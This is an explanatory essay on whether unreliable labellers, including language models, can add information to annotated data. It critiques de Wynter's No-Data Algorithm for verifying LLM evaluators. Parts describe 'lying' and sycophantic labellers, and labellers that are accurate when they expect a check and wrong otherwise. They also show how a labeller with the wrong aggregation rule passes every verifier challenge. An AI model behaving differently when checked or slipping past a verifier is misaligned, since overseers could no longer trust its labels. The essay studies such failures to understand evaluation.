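# Can annotation add information when the labeller is unreliable?

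## What a label can tell us, and what makes a labeller unreliable

In data annotation, people or programs attach labels to items. A label may record that an e-mail is spam, that an X-ray shows a fracture or that a chatbot's answer is correct. Engineers use labelled items both to train machine-learning models and to test them, so labelling errors can make a model worse and make its test results less accurate. Crowd workers and specialists once supplied nearly all of these labels, but language models now supply many of them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, attributes this shift to the demand for very large datasets.

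*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025), a paper on testing such automated labellers without labelled data, concludes that users who cannot fully trust an evaluator cannot annotate data with it, because they would be creating information from nothing. When is that true, and what does a user need to know beforehand for an unreliable labeller's labels to add information?

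### Items, rules and true labels

Let x be an item and f the labelling rule, which gives each item its true label, Y = f(x). A labeller, whether a person or a model, looks at x and reports a label L, which may differ from Y. In the simplest case, Y and L are each either yes or no. The labeller's accuracy α is the share of items on which L = Y, and its error rate is η = 1 − α. The user, who collects the reported labels to learn something from them, sees x and L but not Y, and usually does not know f.

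All of this assumes that each item has exactly one true label, which is false or at least doubtful for some tasks. Some questions have no answer. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) gives the example of a living person's death date, for which the correct output is "unknown". Other questions have an answer that nobody can observe, such as whether a patient would have recovered from a cardiac arrest if doctors had not withdrawn life support. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ten ways of handling these missing labels, including copying the label of the most similar patient and averaging three experts' estimates.

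Hate speech poses a different difficulty, because people who understand a post equally well may still judge it differently. According to *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a majority vote then hides a real difference of view. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat annotation as measurement and build statistical models for tasks where all labellers share one truth and for tasks where each labeller has a separate truth. They also offer a diagnostic for which assumption fits a given task better.

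Accuracy, error rate and every other quantity built on Y require a single f. If a task lacks one, its designers can sometimes restate the task so that it has one. For example, people may never agree on whether a post is hateful, but the designers can ask instead whether most of fifty named moderators would call it hateful, which is a question of fact.

### Measuring what a label reveals

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty by entropy. If a share p of the items have the true label yes, the entropy of Y in bits is

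H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes/no label has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. If only a tenth of the items are "yes", the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is already right nine times out of ten.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty the reported label removes. Write H(Y | L) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the user has seen L. Then

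I(Y; L) = H(Y) − H(Y | L).

On balanced yes/no items, a labeller who always reports the truth reveals 1 bit per item, and one who tosses a coin reveals none. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that the mutual information between the true answer Y and the label L is never negative, and is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

A single report can leave the user less certain than before, even if reports reduce uncertainty on average. Suppose a house is unsafe if either its wiring or its gas supply is faulty, and each is faulty with probability one half, independently of the other. The house is then unsafe with probability three quarters, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If an inspector truthfully reports that the wiring is sound, the probability falls to one half and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If the inspector instead reports a fault, the house is certainly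 unsafe and the entropy falls to zero. The average entropy after the inspection is 0.5 bits, down from 0.81, so the inspection informs the user.

The third tool is the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone produces a new signal Z from L alone, with no other access to Y. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; L).

If a clerk copies a labeller's yes/no answers into a spreadsheet and tries to correct some of them without looking at the items, the spreadsheet cannot contain more information about the true labels than the original answers did. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Xie summarises in lecture notes for a course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

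The information that L and Z jointly carry about Y equals both I(Y; L) + I(Y; Z | L) and I(Y; Z) + I(Y; L | Z), where the bar means "given that the user already has". Z came from L alone, so it adds nothing once the user has L, and I(Y; Z | L) = 0. Since I(Y; L | Z) cannot be negative, I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; L).

The theorem holds only if Z came from L alone. A clerk who reads the e-mails is a second source of information, so the corrected spreadsheet may be much better than the original answers. The theorem also applies to the labeller, whose reports about the rule f can carry no more information about it than the labeller has picked up through training, experience or instructions. Labels cannot create information from nothing, in the precise sense that a labeller who has had no direct or indirect contact with f reveals nothing about it.

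### One item, or the rule for all of them

A label may inform the user about the true label of one item, or about the rule f, which also covers items that nobody has labelled. If the user already knows f, and f is deterministic, the user can work out f(x) for every x. No uncertainty about Y remains once x is known, so a label adds no information in Shannon's sense, however accurate it is. Entropy doesn't measure the work needed to compute f(x), though. Whether a particular 300-digit number is prime follows from the definition of a prime, so the answer has zero entropy, but a user without a computer would still find a label useful, even if it taught them nothing about the rule.

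People mostly collect labels to learn the rule f. How much one label reveals depends on which rules the user thinks possible. Suppose seven apples are lined up from least to most ripe, and the true label is yes ("ripe enough to sell") from some point in the row onward. If the eight possible dividing points are equally likely, the user's uncertainty about f is 3 bits. A correct label on the middle apple halves the possibilities, and two more well-chosen correct labels settle the rule for the whole row. If instead all 2⁷ = 128 patterns of yes and no are equally likely, the uncertainty is 7 bits, and a label on one apple reveals nothing about the other six.

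Collecting more unlabelled items does not remove this kind of ignorance. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves this for a game in which a learner builds a predictor from a labelled sample and a tester tries to estimate how often the predictor errs. If two rules agree on every labelled item, the learner builds the same predictor under both. The tester then gets the same outputs whichever rule is true, however many unlabelled items she runs the predictor on, so the error in her estimate cannot shrink to zero.

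### Inaccurate, uninformative, untrusted

Calling a labeller "bad" conflates three properties. An inaccurate labeller has a high error rate. An uninformative labeller reports labels that are independent of the true ones. An untrusted labeller may be excellent, but the user has no accepted way of assessing its performance.

The difference between accuracy and information is easiest to see when one class is rare. If a tenth of the items are truly yes, for example, H(Y) is 0.47 bits.

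| Labeller's habit | Accuracy | Mutual information with the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the true label | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Always reports "no" | 90% | 0 bits |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always reports the opposite of the true label | 0% | 0.47 bits |

A labeller who always reports "no" is highly accurate when positive items are rare, but is useless for finding them. A labeller who is always wrong on yes-or-no labels provides as much information as a perfect one, provided the user knows the labels are reversed. Flipping every label then raises accuracy from 0% to 100% without changing the mutual information between the labels and the truth. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the flip adds no information to the original reports.

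Trust matters because of that proviso. De Wynter calls an evaluator trustworthy when there is an agreed way to measure its performance as a labeller, so a flawless labeller whom nobody can check is not trustworthy by this definition. A lack of trust can make labels less informative to the user, and mutual information can measure the loss. Suppose the user thinks a labeller is equally likely to be always right or always reversed. Under the user's own probabilities, a single label from this labeller has zero mutual information with the true label, even if the labeller is in fact perfect. The table therefore gives the value of labels to a user who knows each labeller's habit, and a user who does not know it may get less from the same labels.

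### Four ways of being unreliable

A labeller may make errors at a known rate, as a home medical test does when its leaflet lists its error rates. The user cannot tell which results are wrong but can allow for the errors in any calculation.

More often, the labeller's error rate is unknown and could even be zero. Asking the same question twice catches only some errors, as two examples from Chew and colleagues show. A tired or distracted annotator marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on the next, so asking twice reveals the inconsistency. An annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and fractures as false both times, so the error goes undetected.

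De Wynter uses "lying" to describe both uninformed labellers, which guess, and "sycophantic" ones, which are confident without knowledge. Neither kind needs to intend anything. A sycophantic labeller may do well on familiar material and fail elsewhere, so an error rate measured on one set of items may not hold on another.

Labellers may also share errors. Three friends may give the same wrong closing time for a shop because they all read the same outdated web page, and their agreement makes the mistake more convincing. Chew and colleagues split a labelling error into parts that belong to the item, the labeller and the occasion. The item's part is the same for everyone who labels it, so a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence can lead many careful people to the same wrong answer. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience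 of annotation projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They add causes that come from how the work is set up. Annotators can agree while they all misread the concept, start from the same flawed assumption or follow an unclear instruction in the same way.

Finally, a labeller may choose its errors to suit its own aims. A used-car seller who is asked whether the car has ever been in a crash is likely to give the answer that helps the sale. *An Analytic Approach to People Evaluation in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2012) describes workers who misjudge others' contributions to harm or support them, and workers who open a second account as a requester, submit tasks, complete them and approve their own work to improve their reputation. The motive need not be hostile. Munir and colleagues report that workers in precarious jobs give the labels they think the requester wants, because an honest answer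 may cost them money. An error rate describes such a labeller poorly, because the labeller can be accurate when it expects a check and inaccurate when an error serves its aims.

These categories overlap. "Known" and "unknown" describe what the user knows about the error rate, so a kitchen thermometer moves from unknown to known when someone tests it in boiling water. Labellers can make shared or chosen errors whether or not the user has any idea of the error rate.

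### What a user may know beforehand

Reported labels depend on both f and the labeller's errors, and different combinations of the two can produce the same labels. Suppose a labeller who can choose only "cat" or "dog" calls ten photographs "cat". The photographs may all show cats, or they may all show dogs and the labeller has swapped the two words. Prior information is anything that lets the user rule out some of these combinations, or consider them less likely, before seeing the labels.

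The most direct form is a set of trusted labels, which the user accepts as correct. Harvey and colleagues point out that these are often expert judgements standing in for the truth, and that a user who had the truth for every item would not need annotation. But a sample can be enough for measurement. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability*, a constant times ln(1/δ)/ε² fresh labelled items are enough to estimate a predictor's score to within ε, with a probability δ of failure. Halving ε takes four times as many labels, but the number does not grow with the size of the dataset.

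A bound on the error rate can be useful even when the exact rate is unknown. For example, a user who knows only that the labeller is right more than half the time can rule out the possibility that everything labelled "cat" is a dog.

When several labellers judge the same items, the user may know or assume something about how their errors are related. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, knowing one labeller's errors doesn't help predict another's. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) assumes a version of this, in which annotators are independent given both the true label and the item. It evaluates each annotator by how well the other annotators' labels predict theirs. The three friends and their web page violate the assumption, and the person asking couldn't tell from their answers alone.

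A rubric, the written criteria for judging an item, narrows down f itself. De Wynter assumes that f has two stages. A rubric C turns the item into a list of answers to yes/no criteria, and an aggregator σ turns the list into a label, for example by answering yes only if every criterion holds. Such a rubric provides substantial knowledge about the task, even before any item has a label. It can also introduce error unnoticed. If the user does not know the real criteria and writes a substitute, any guarantee about the labels applies to the substitute.

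The data may also have structure, like the row of apples with its single dividing point. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes methods for reconciling conflicting claims from several sources. These methods can express relations among the items as constraints, such as that a person's date of death cannot precede the date of birth. Harvey and colleagues give a simpler example, in which anyone can reject the label "strawberry" on a photograph of a tree without knowing the tree's species. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Data Reliability Scoring*, use a second set of observations, which come from experiments whose details the user does not know. Their score compares a reported dataset with those observations and can rank datasets by their closeness to the truth without access to the true labels.

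## The claim that an untrusted labeller cannot annotate data

De Wynter first released the paper that makes this claim in June 2025 as *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, and gave it its current title in the fourth version. De Wynter's website still listed it as a preprint in June 2026, and nobody appears to have published a review or reply.

Most of the paper is about an algorithm for deciding whether to trust a labeller when no trusted labels exist. De Wynter has in mind fields such as medicine, market research and languages with few written resources, where a language model might be a good judge but nobody has the labels to check it. His blog post *The No-Data Algorithm*, from July 2025, lists three ways to show that a labeller works: test it statistically, take it on faith, or prove it formally. Testing needs labels, and he dismisses faith as unscientific, which leaves proof. He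 infers his claim about annotation from the accuracy guarantee that he proves for the algorithm.

### How the No-Data Algorithm works

The algorithm has two players, the labeller and a verifier that questions it. Both have the item x and the rubric C, but neither has any trusted labels. De Wynter considers his two-stage rule, f = σC, a weak assumption, because an item must have some reason for its label, and if it has several, something must combine them. The algorithm does not give the aggregator σ to either player. Since C is public, a labeller who claims to know f is in effect claiming to know σ.

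His first experiment uses strings of zeros and ones, with three criteria:

- the string has an even number of ones;
- it starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both;
- it has more than five ones.

The aggregator is a majority vote. For example, the string 01101110 has five ones, so the answers to the first and last criteria are no. It starts with a zero and does not contain 10101, so the middle answer is yes. The rubric output is 010, and the majority vote gives the label 0.

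The verifier tests the labeller on a string x by asking for a new, similar string x′ that should have the same label. After the labeller commits to x′ and a label for it, the verifier picks one of two challenges with equal probability.

The answers challenge checks whether C(x′) = C(x). The structure challenge checks whether x′ gets those answers in the same way as x does. To test this, the verifier breaks every compound criterion into its parts. The middle criterion above becomes three checks ("starts with a zero", "contains 10101" and the combination of the two), so the three criteria become five checks in total.

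Suppose the labeller offers the string 10101000. This string's rubric output is also 010, so it passes the answers challenge. It fails the structure challenge because it meets the middle criterion by containing 10101, whereas the original string met it by starting with a zero. The string 00000001 would pass both challenges.

The players repeat this for up to r rounds, and de Wynter uses r = 3 in his experiments. One failure ends the test for that item. If the labeller passes every round, the algorithm counts a success and keeps the label. If the labeller fails, the algorithm flips the label with probability φ, which the user chooses. The user gets a full set of labels and a success rate, which is the share of items on which the labeller passed. De Wynter wants users to base their trust on the success rate. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of items times r, and he suggests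 running the algorithm on a small sample to calibrate a labeller before using it more widely.

### The accuracy bound

De Wynter argues that a labeller who does not know f passes a single round with probability 1/4, and therefore passes all r rounds with probability (1/4)^r. For three rounds that is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

He then assumes that the labeller "lies" about an item exactly when it labels that item wrongly, and the rest of the proof depends on this assumption. The items are split evenly between two classes, and the labeller's accuracy is α.

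Under this assumption, a wrong label can stay wrong in two ways. The labeller may survive all r rounds, with probability (1/4)^r. Or the verifier may catch it, with probability 1 − (1/4)^r, after which the algorithm leaves the label unflipped with probability 1 − φ. Adding these together gives

(1/4)^r + (1 − φ)(1 − (1/4)^r) = 1 − φ + φ(1/4)^r.

A share 1 − α of the labels were wrong to begin with, so the accuracy of the final labels is

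1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ + φ(1/4)^r).

De Wynter's derivation puts an upper limit on the errors, so this expression is a lower limit on the expected accuracy, although he prints it as an upper limit. It equals the expected accuracy if a wrong label survives with probability exactly (1/4)^r, which the calculations below assume.

### From the bound to "information out of thin air"

In discussing the bound, de Wynter considers a labeller with zero accuracy. He writes that the labelling is then completely unknowable for any φ, because otherwise one could create information without prior knowledge of f. His conclusion is much broader. He writes that "when the evaluator cannot be fully trusted, the data cannot be annotated," because there is no prior information on the data. His argument is roughly as follows.

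1. The user has no trusted labels.
2. The user cannot trust the labeller.
3. Therefore the user has no source of information about the true labels.
4. Without such a source, any labels would be information created from nothing, so the user cannot annotate the data.

The data-processing inequality supports the last step, but there is a problem with the step to the third line, and de Wynter's own bound shows why. The following calculations are not in his paper.

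With α = 0, φ = 1 and r = 3, the bound gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/64, or 98.4%, for the final labels. De Wynter calls this case unknowable for any φ, but according to his theorem the algorithm recovers nearly every label. The result looks like ignorance only for middling values of φ, such as φ = 0.5, where the same formula gives 49.2%.

A user can simply reverse labels that are always wrong, but the bound also gives high accuracy for a labeller who tosses a fair coin. De Wynter says that when labellers don't know the answer, flipping their labels only produces more noise and leaves the "background entropy" unchanged. That is correct if the flips are random. But with α = 0.5, φ = 1 and r = 3, the bound gives an accuracy of 99.2%, even though the coin provides no information about the correct labels.

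The information comes from the verifier. If the labeller fails a challenge only when its label is wrong, a failure proves that the opposite label is true. A pass leaves a 1 in 65 chance that the label is wrong. A coin-toss label carries no information about the true label on its own, but together with the verifier's verdict it carries about 0.94 bits out of a possible 1.

A user with such a verifier wouldn't need a labeller, because they could assign labels by coin toss, submit them and flip whichever ones failed. The theorem therefore assumes a source of information about the true labels other than trusted labels and a trusted labeller, which the third line of the argument rules out.

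### What the rubric supplies

The verifier has no labels and doesn't know σ, so whatever it knows about f beforehand comes from the rubric, which can greatly reduce the uncertainty about the labels. Each test set in the string experiment has 498 strings. If the user thought every pattern of labels equally likely, the uncertainty would be 498 bits. Three yes/no criteria give only eight possible rubric outputs, and all strings with the same output have the same label, so the uncertainty falls to at most 8 bits. Correct labels for eight strings, one for each rubric output, would then determine the rest.

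If the user also knows that σ is a majority vote, the user has nothing left to find out. In the string experiment, the verifier was a rule-matching program that could apply the criteria to any string. If it had also been given σ, it could have labelled the whole test set by itself.

Counting ones is an easy case because a program can do it. But if the criterion is "the response must be grammatically correct" and the response is in a language the user cannot read, the rubric alone doesn't give the user C(x), the verdict on whether the response meets the criterion. A verifier has to apply the rubric. The prior information is then partly in the rubric and partly in the user's reasons for thinking that the verifier reads the language well enough.

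In either case the rubric is prior information about the task, so the premise "no prior information on the data" is false for every experiment in the paper. De Wynter's argument would hold for a user who had no rubric and no other information that made some labellings more likely than others, but that user could not run the No-Data Algorithm.

### What the challenges can detect

Both challenges compare x′ with x under the criteria. Neither involves σ, the only part of f that the labeller is supposed to know and the verifier isn't. A labeller can therefore be wrong about σ and still pass.

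Suppose a company sorts e-mail using two criteria: the sender is unknown, and the message asks for money. A message is spam only if it meets both, but the labeller believes that either one is enough. It therefore wrongly labels a stranger's message about opening hours as spam. When challenged, it writes another message from a stranger, this time asking about parking. Both messages have the rubric output "yes, no", and neither criterion is compound, so the new message passes whichever challenge the verifier picks. The labeller can repeat this for any number of rounds. There are 16 ways to turn two yes/no answers into a yes/no label, and the challenges do not distinguish between any of them.

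De Wynter's proof excludes this case by stipulation. Being able to pass both challenges would mean that the labeller can apply C, but he takes it to mean that the labeller knows f, and so argues that it could prepare an x′ to pass one challenge but not both.

In de Wynter's follow-up test named "σ unknown", the labeller could produce the rubric output but did not necessarily know how the compound criteria break down into parts. It lacked only part of the rubric, so the test does not answer this objection, despite its name. The labeller passed on about 15 to 17% of the familiar items, and de Wynter notes that it would have passed the structure challenge every time if there had been no compound criteria.

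The assumption that labellers fail the challenge exactly when their labels are wrong is doubtful. A labeller who applies the rubric perfectly but aggregates the answers wrongly will pass with wrong labels. If a labeller misjudges one of three criteria, they may fail the challenge even though the label is right, because the majority vote can stay the same.

The figure of 1/4 per round also looks too low. De Wynter considers a labeller that has prepared an x′ to pass one challenge and cannot pass the other. Each challenge comes up with probability 1/2, and from this he concludes that the labeller gets through a round with probability 1/4. But if the labeller passes whenever the challenge it prepared for comes up, it gets through half the time. For the probability to be 1/4, it would also have to fail that challenge half the time, and neither the proof nor the blog post gives a reason why it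 would.

If a cheat's chance of surviving each round is 1/2 instead of 1/4, it survives three rounds with probability 1/8 rather than 1/64. The algorithm then catches 87.5% of such cheats instead of 98.4%. Running six rounds brings the survival probability back to 1/64, but more rounds would not help with the mistaken spam labeller.

### The experiments

De Wynter tested each labeller on a familiar task, which he calls "in-phenomenon", and an unfamiliar one, which he calls "out-of-phenomenon".

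In the string experiment, the labellers were a decision tree trained on strings from the familiar task and o3-mini, an OpenAI language model given the familiar task's rubric and five examples. The unfamiliar task had a different rubric, with criteria such as whether the string ends in a one. The verifier received the correct rubric for each task, but o3-mini kept the familiar rubric on the unfamiliar task, so it followed the wrong instructions while claiming to know the right ones.

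The other experiment, in West Frisian, is closer to how people would use the algorithm. The language has about half a million speakers and almost no labelled data. De Wynter collected 1,015 pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's response, had them professionally translated into West Frisian, and had four native speakers annotate them. The prompts came from public collections of general questions, exam questions, code and real chatbot conversations, and the responses came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The familiar rubric has six criteria, including that the response must be in West Frisian, must be correct and must not be cut off. A response is acceptable only if it meets all six. The unfamiliar rubric has different requirements, such as a response in Dutch, references to Dutch culture and a section marked as a summary or conclusion. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, was both the labeller and the verifier, with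 different prompts.

The table below compares the results with what they would have been if labellers failed exactly when they were wrong. The middle column of figures is calculated from the theorem as α + (1 − α)/64 and does not come from de Wynter.

| Labeller and task | Accuracy | Success rate if only wrong labels fail | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, familiar strings | 62.2% | 62.8% | 100% |
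| Decision tree, unfamiliar strings | 54.2% | 54.9% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini, familiar strings | 99.8% | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| o3-mini, unfamiliar strings | 60.6% | 61.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, familiar West Frisian rubric | 76.3% | 76.7% | 86–88% |
| GPT-4.1, unfamiliar West Frisian rubric | 51.5% | 52.3% | 1–2% |

De Wynter emphasises the large gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in the last column. In West Frisian, GPT-4.1 succeeded on nearly nine items out of ten with the familiar rubric and on almost none with the unfamiliar one. A user who saw a success rate of 1% would have good reason to stop.

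The success rate is a poor measure of how often a labeller is right. The decision tree succeeded on every familiar string, even though it mislabelled about 188 of the 498. De Wynter explains that its generator acted as an oracle that convinced the verifier every time. On the unfamiliar strings, the tree was right more than half the time but succeeded on fewer than one in twenty. Anyone who chose between the two labellers by their success rates on the familiar strings would have picked the tree, which was 62% accurate, over o3-mini, which made almost no mistakes.

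De Wynter suggests reading accuracy and success rate together. He writes that low accuracy with a high success rate points to an uninformed labeller, and high accuracy with a low success rate points to deception. But he designed the algorithm for users without trusted labels, who cannot measure accuracy.

Success rates are not even reliably higher on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. In the results above, o3-mini chose its similar strings from a list. When de Wynter had four language models write new strings instead, three of them had higher success rates on the unfamiliar task. GPT-4o passed on about 6% of familiar strings and 34% of unfamiliar ones, whereas when it chose from the list, the rates were 29% and 11%. The reversals were smaller for the other two, a DeepSeek model and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open model. All three models were poor at the familiar task, with accuracies between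 50 and 61%, and de Wynter takes this to mean that weak labellers get low success rates whatever the setting. A user without labels would find it hard to tell which of these situations applied.

A three-class version of the West Frisian task raises a similar problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 71.8%, not far from its two-class accuracy, but its success rate on the familiar rubric fell to between 35 and 39%. De Wynter lets users set the threshold for trusting a labeller, but it is hard to see how they would choose one from figures like these.

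### Did flipping the failures help?

De Wynter recommends a small φ for accurate labellers, and his results support this. If failures identified wrong labels, flipping more of them would improve the final labels, and φ = 1 would always be the best choice.

In one run with o3-mini on familiar strings, the algorithm flipped every label that had failed, or 46.2% of all labels. (The appendix table lists this run under φ = 0, but the successes and flips add up to 100%.) According to the theorem, the result should have been nearly perfect. Instead, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 54.0%, because nearly all the flipped labels had been right.

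The West Frisian results show the same pattern less strongly. The next table compares de Wynter's reported accuracy on the familiar rubric with two calculations that he does not make. One uses his theorem, and the other is for a case in which the algorithm flips the same number of randomly chosen labels.

| φ | Accuracy by the theorem | Accuracy with random flips | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
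| 0.1 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| 0.3 | 83.3% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.6% | 71.4% | 72.4% |

The reported figures are only about one percentage point better than random flipping. At φ = 0.7, the algorithm flipped about 48 of the 515 test labels. If GPT-4.1 gave the same labels as in the run without challenges, roughly 34 of those 48 were correct before the flip. A failed challenge was therefore very weak evidence that the label was wrong.

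Failures did carry some information when the labeller was Qwen, which has no known proficiency in West Frisian. De Wynter paired it with GPT-4.1 as the verifier to see how the algorithm treats an honest but incompetent labeller. Qwen's success rate was about 35% with the correct rubric and about 2% with the unfamiliar one. The accuracy of the final labels rose from 55.5% to 62.5% as φ went from 0.1 to 0.7. So a competent verifier can improve a weak labeller's labels, as one would expect if the information comes from the verifier.

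### Labels in the West Frisian experiment

The West Frisian experiment also used more prior information than the algorithm's name suggests. De Wynter split the data into 500 items for training and 515 for testing, and used known labels to find the best prompts for the final label and for the separate criteria. He compares this to a user tuning a verifier before deployment. Such tuning is reasonable, but it requires trusted labels for at least one task. If he had kept the 500 labelled items for testing, he could have used them to estimate GPT-4.1's accuracy directly, to within about four percentage points.

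The prompt also contained the aggregator, σ, which gives a response a score of zero if any criterion scores zero. GPT-4.1 didn't need prior knowledge of this rule, so the experiment tested how well it could apply the criteria.

It is also unclear how much the low success rate on the unfamiliar rubric shows about detecting liars. According to the appendix, the verifier always checked for the criteria from the familiar rubric, so a labeller could apply the unfamiliar one perfectly and still fail. Catching a labeller that is using the wrong instructions is useful, but it is easier than catching one that has the right instructions and misunderstands the task. The Qwen run is the only West Frisian evidence on the harder case.

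De Wynter compared the No-Data Algorithm with two simple ways of combining predictions from GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen: averaging and majority vote. On the familiar rubric, averaging was 80.6% accurate and majority vote was 75.5% accurate. The algorithm's best accuracy was 76.9%, so a user who wanted labels would have done better by averaging.

De Wynter objects that these ensembles give users no indication of when to distrust them. He measured the share of items on which the models agreed, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for agreement by chance. On the familiar rubric, kappa was about 0.38, which is poor on a conventional scale, although the combined labels were good. On the unfamiliar rubric, kappa was zero, but the majority vote still scored 61.6%. He calls above-chance accuracy impossible in this setting and takes it as a sign that voting is vulnerable to deception.

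He is right that nobody can tell how accurate a labeller is from an uncalibrated agreement score. But "impossible" is too strong. He says himself that the two rubrics overlap, and both require, for instance, that the response not be cut off. Labels made under one rubric could therefore match those made under the other more often than chance without any deception.

### De Wynter's replies

De Wynter anticipates several objections, and his main answer is that the algorithm exists to establish trust, not to label data. He treats φ as a secondary setting that users can tune later, and the blog post advises them to rely on the success rate and ignore the flipped labels. This answers the concern about poor results from flipping, but it does not support the claim that data cannot be annotated when the labeller is not fully trusted, because that claim is about labelling. If the success rate indicates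 how good the labels are, a user who sees a high one has learned something about the true labels without having trusted the labeller beforehand.

The blog post is closer to this view than the paper's conclusion is. It says that labelling without existing labels is possible provided the labeller proves it can be trusted. For labellers that get some items right and some wrong, it leaves the decision to the scientist. On this reading, "cannot be fully trusted" in the paper means something like "has failed the test", and the claim becomes a recommendation not to use labels from a labeller that failed. That is sensible advice in most cases, but such labels can still contain information, as o3-mini's did. It failed on almost a fifth of the familiar strings, yet 99.8% of its labels were correct.

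Another objection is that a labeller may guess a label correctly but fail the challenges. De Wynter considers this outside the paper's scope because someone who can guess a label but not explain it has given no reason for trust, especially where there are no references. This is persuasive for a doctor deciding whether to act on a single diagnosis, but less so for a dataset. People often use instruments they can't question, such as thermometers, because they have checked the readings against something else. The accuracy bound also assumes that correct labels pass the challenges, so it no longer applies if they can fail.

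He also addresses the worry that using GPT-4.1 to check GPT-4.1 is circular. He answers that the labeller and the verifier have different tasks, that he tuned the verifier on the familiar case, and that experiments with other models gave similar results. The tuning is the strongest of these points, and it depends on labels. The Qwen run shows that GPT-4.1 can reject another model's work, but not whether it would reject its own mistakes, for example if it misunderstood the same West Frisian idiom in both roles.

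On the rubric, de Wynter concedes nearly everything that the criticism above requires. He calls the need for a well-designed rubric a key limitation and writes that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". He also warns that a high success rate does not mean a model is infallible. The trust also applies only to a particular prompt, not to the model in general. He defends the requirement on the grounds that all scientific measurement needs criteria for interpreting outcomes and a way to combine them, so the algorithm asks no more of its users than an ordinary experiment does. This is a good defence of the algorithm, but the requirement also means that the user starts with substantial knowledge of f, so the information in labels that the algorithm helps to produce would not come from nothing.

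### Verifiers that have some labels

De Wynter based his protocol on interactive proofs, in particular the Arthur–Merlin protocol that László Babai introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier's random choices keep the prover from preparing for every question, and the guarantee must hold whatever strategy the prover uses. De Wynter's blog post describes his challenges as "cryptographically secure", but the mistaken spam labeller passes every round with a wrong label, so the protocol does not guarantee correct labels against every strategy.

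In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff study a setting in which a prover proposes a predictor and a verifier must decide whether it is nearly as accurate as the best predictor of a given type. The verifier does not trust the prover, but it has its own labelled examples, drawn at random from the same source as the items the predictor will be used on.

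For some types of predictor, a verifier needs far fewer labelled examples to check a prover's predictor than to learn a good one alone. For others, the verifier can use random examples even though the prover had to choose specific items and obtain their labels. For at least one type, checking takes almost as many labelled examples as learning.

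## A labeller whose error rate is known

A user who has some trusted labels can use them to measure how often a labeller is wrong. Suppose the user has done this and knows the error rate η, but not which labels are wrong.

In the simplest model, the labeller reports the wrong class with probability η, regardless of the item or its correct class, and errors on different items are independent. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel and also use it to model a telegraph line that garbles a fixed share of its dots and dashes.

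### The information in one label

If the two classes are balanced, a "yes" and a "no" from this labeller are equally reliable, and each is wrong with probability η. The user's uncertainty after seeing a label is therefore H(η), the earlier entropy formula with η in place of p. It was 1 bit before, so

I(Y; L) = 1 − H(η).

| Error rate η | Information per label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
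| 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.45 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

The information in a label falls much faster than the labeller's accuracy. A labeller who is right 70% of the time supplies less than a quarter as much information as one who is right 90% of the time.

*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) treats a labeller with error rate η as one who gives the true label with probability 1 − 2η and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Half of the coin tosses are right by luck, so the overall error rate is still η, and the labels look exactly like those of the original labeller. A labeller with η = 0.3 is equivalent to one who answers 40% of the items truthfully and tosses a coin for the other 60%. These labels carry 0.12 bits each on average, but would carry 0.4 if the user could see which answers came from the coin.

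The table is symmetric around η = 0.5 because H(η) = H(1 − η). If the user knows that η is above one half, they can reverse every label, as with the labeller who is always wrong, and reduce an error rate of 90% to 10%.

### Updating on one label, then on several

By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from a labeller with error rate η multiplies the user's odds that an item's true label is yes by (1 − η)/η, and a "no" divides them by the same factor. For η = 0.1 the factor is 9, so if the user starts at even odds, a "yes" raises the probability to 90%.

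If only a tenth of the items are truly yes, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same "yes" label raises them to 1 to 1. A "no" label lowers the probability of yes from 10% to about 1.2%. This labeller is 90% accurate, the same as one who always reports "no", but picks out 18% of the items for a second look, and half of those are truly yes. On average, each label removes 0.21 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about an item.

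Now suppose several labellers judge the same item, all with error rate η and all making their errors independently. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η and each "no" cancels one "yes", so only the margin of the vote matters. With balanced classes and η below one half, the best guess is the majority's answer. Three labellers with η = 0.3 produce a correct majority with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

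With five labellers this rises to 0.837. If η = 0.1, three labellers are enough for 0.972.

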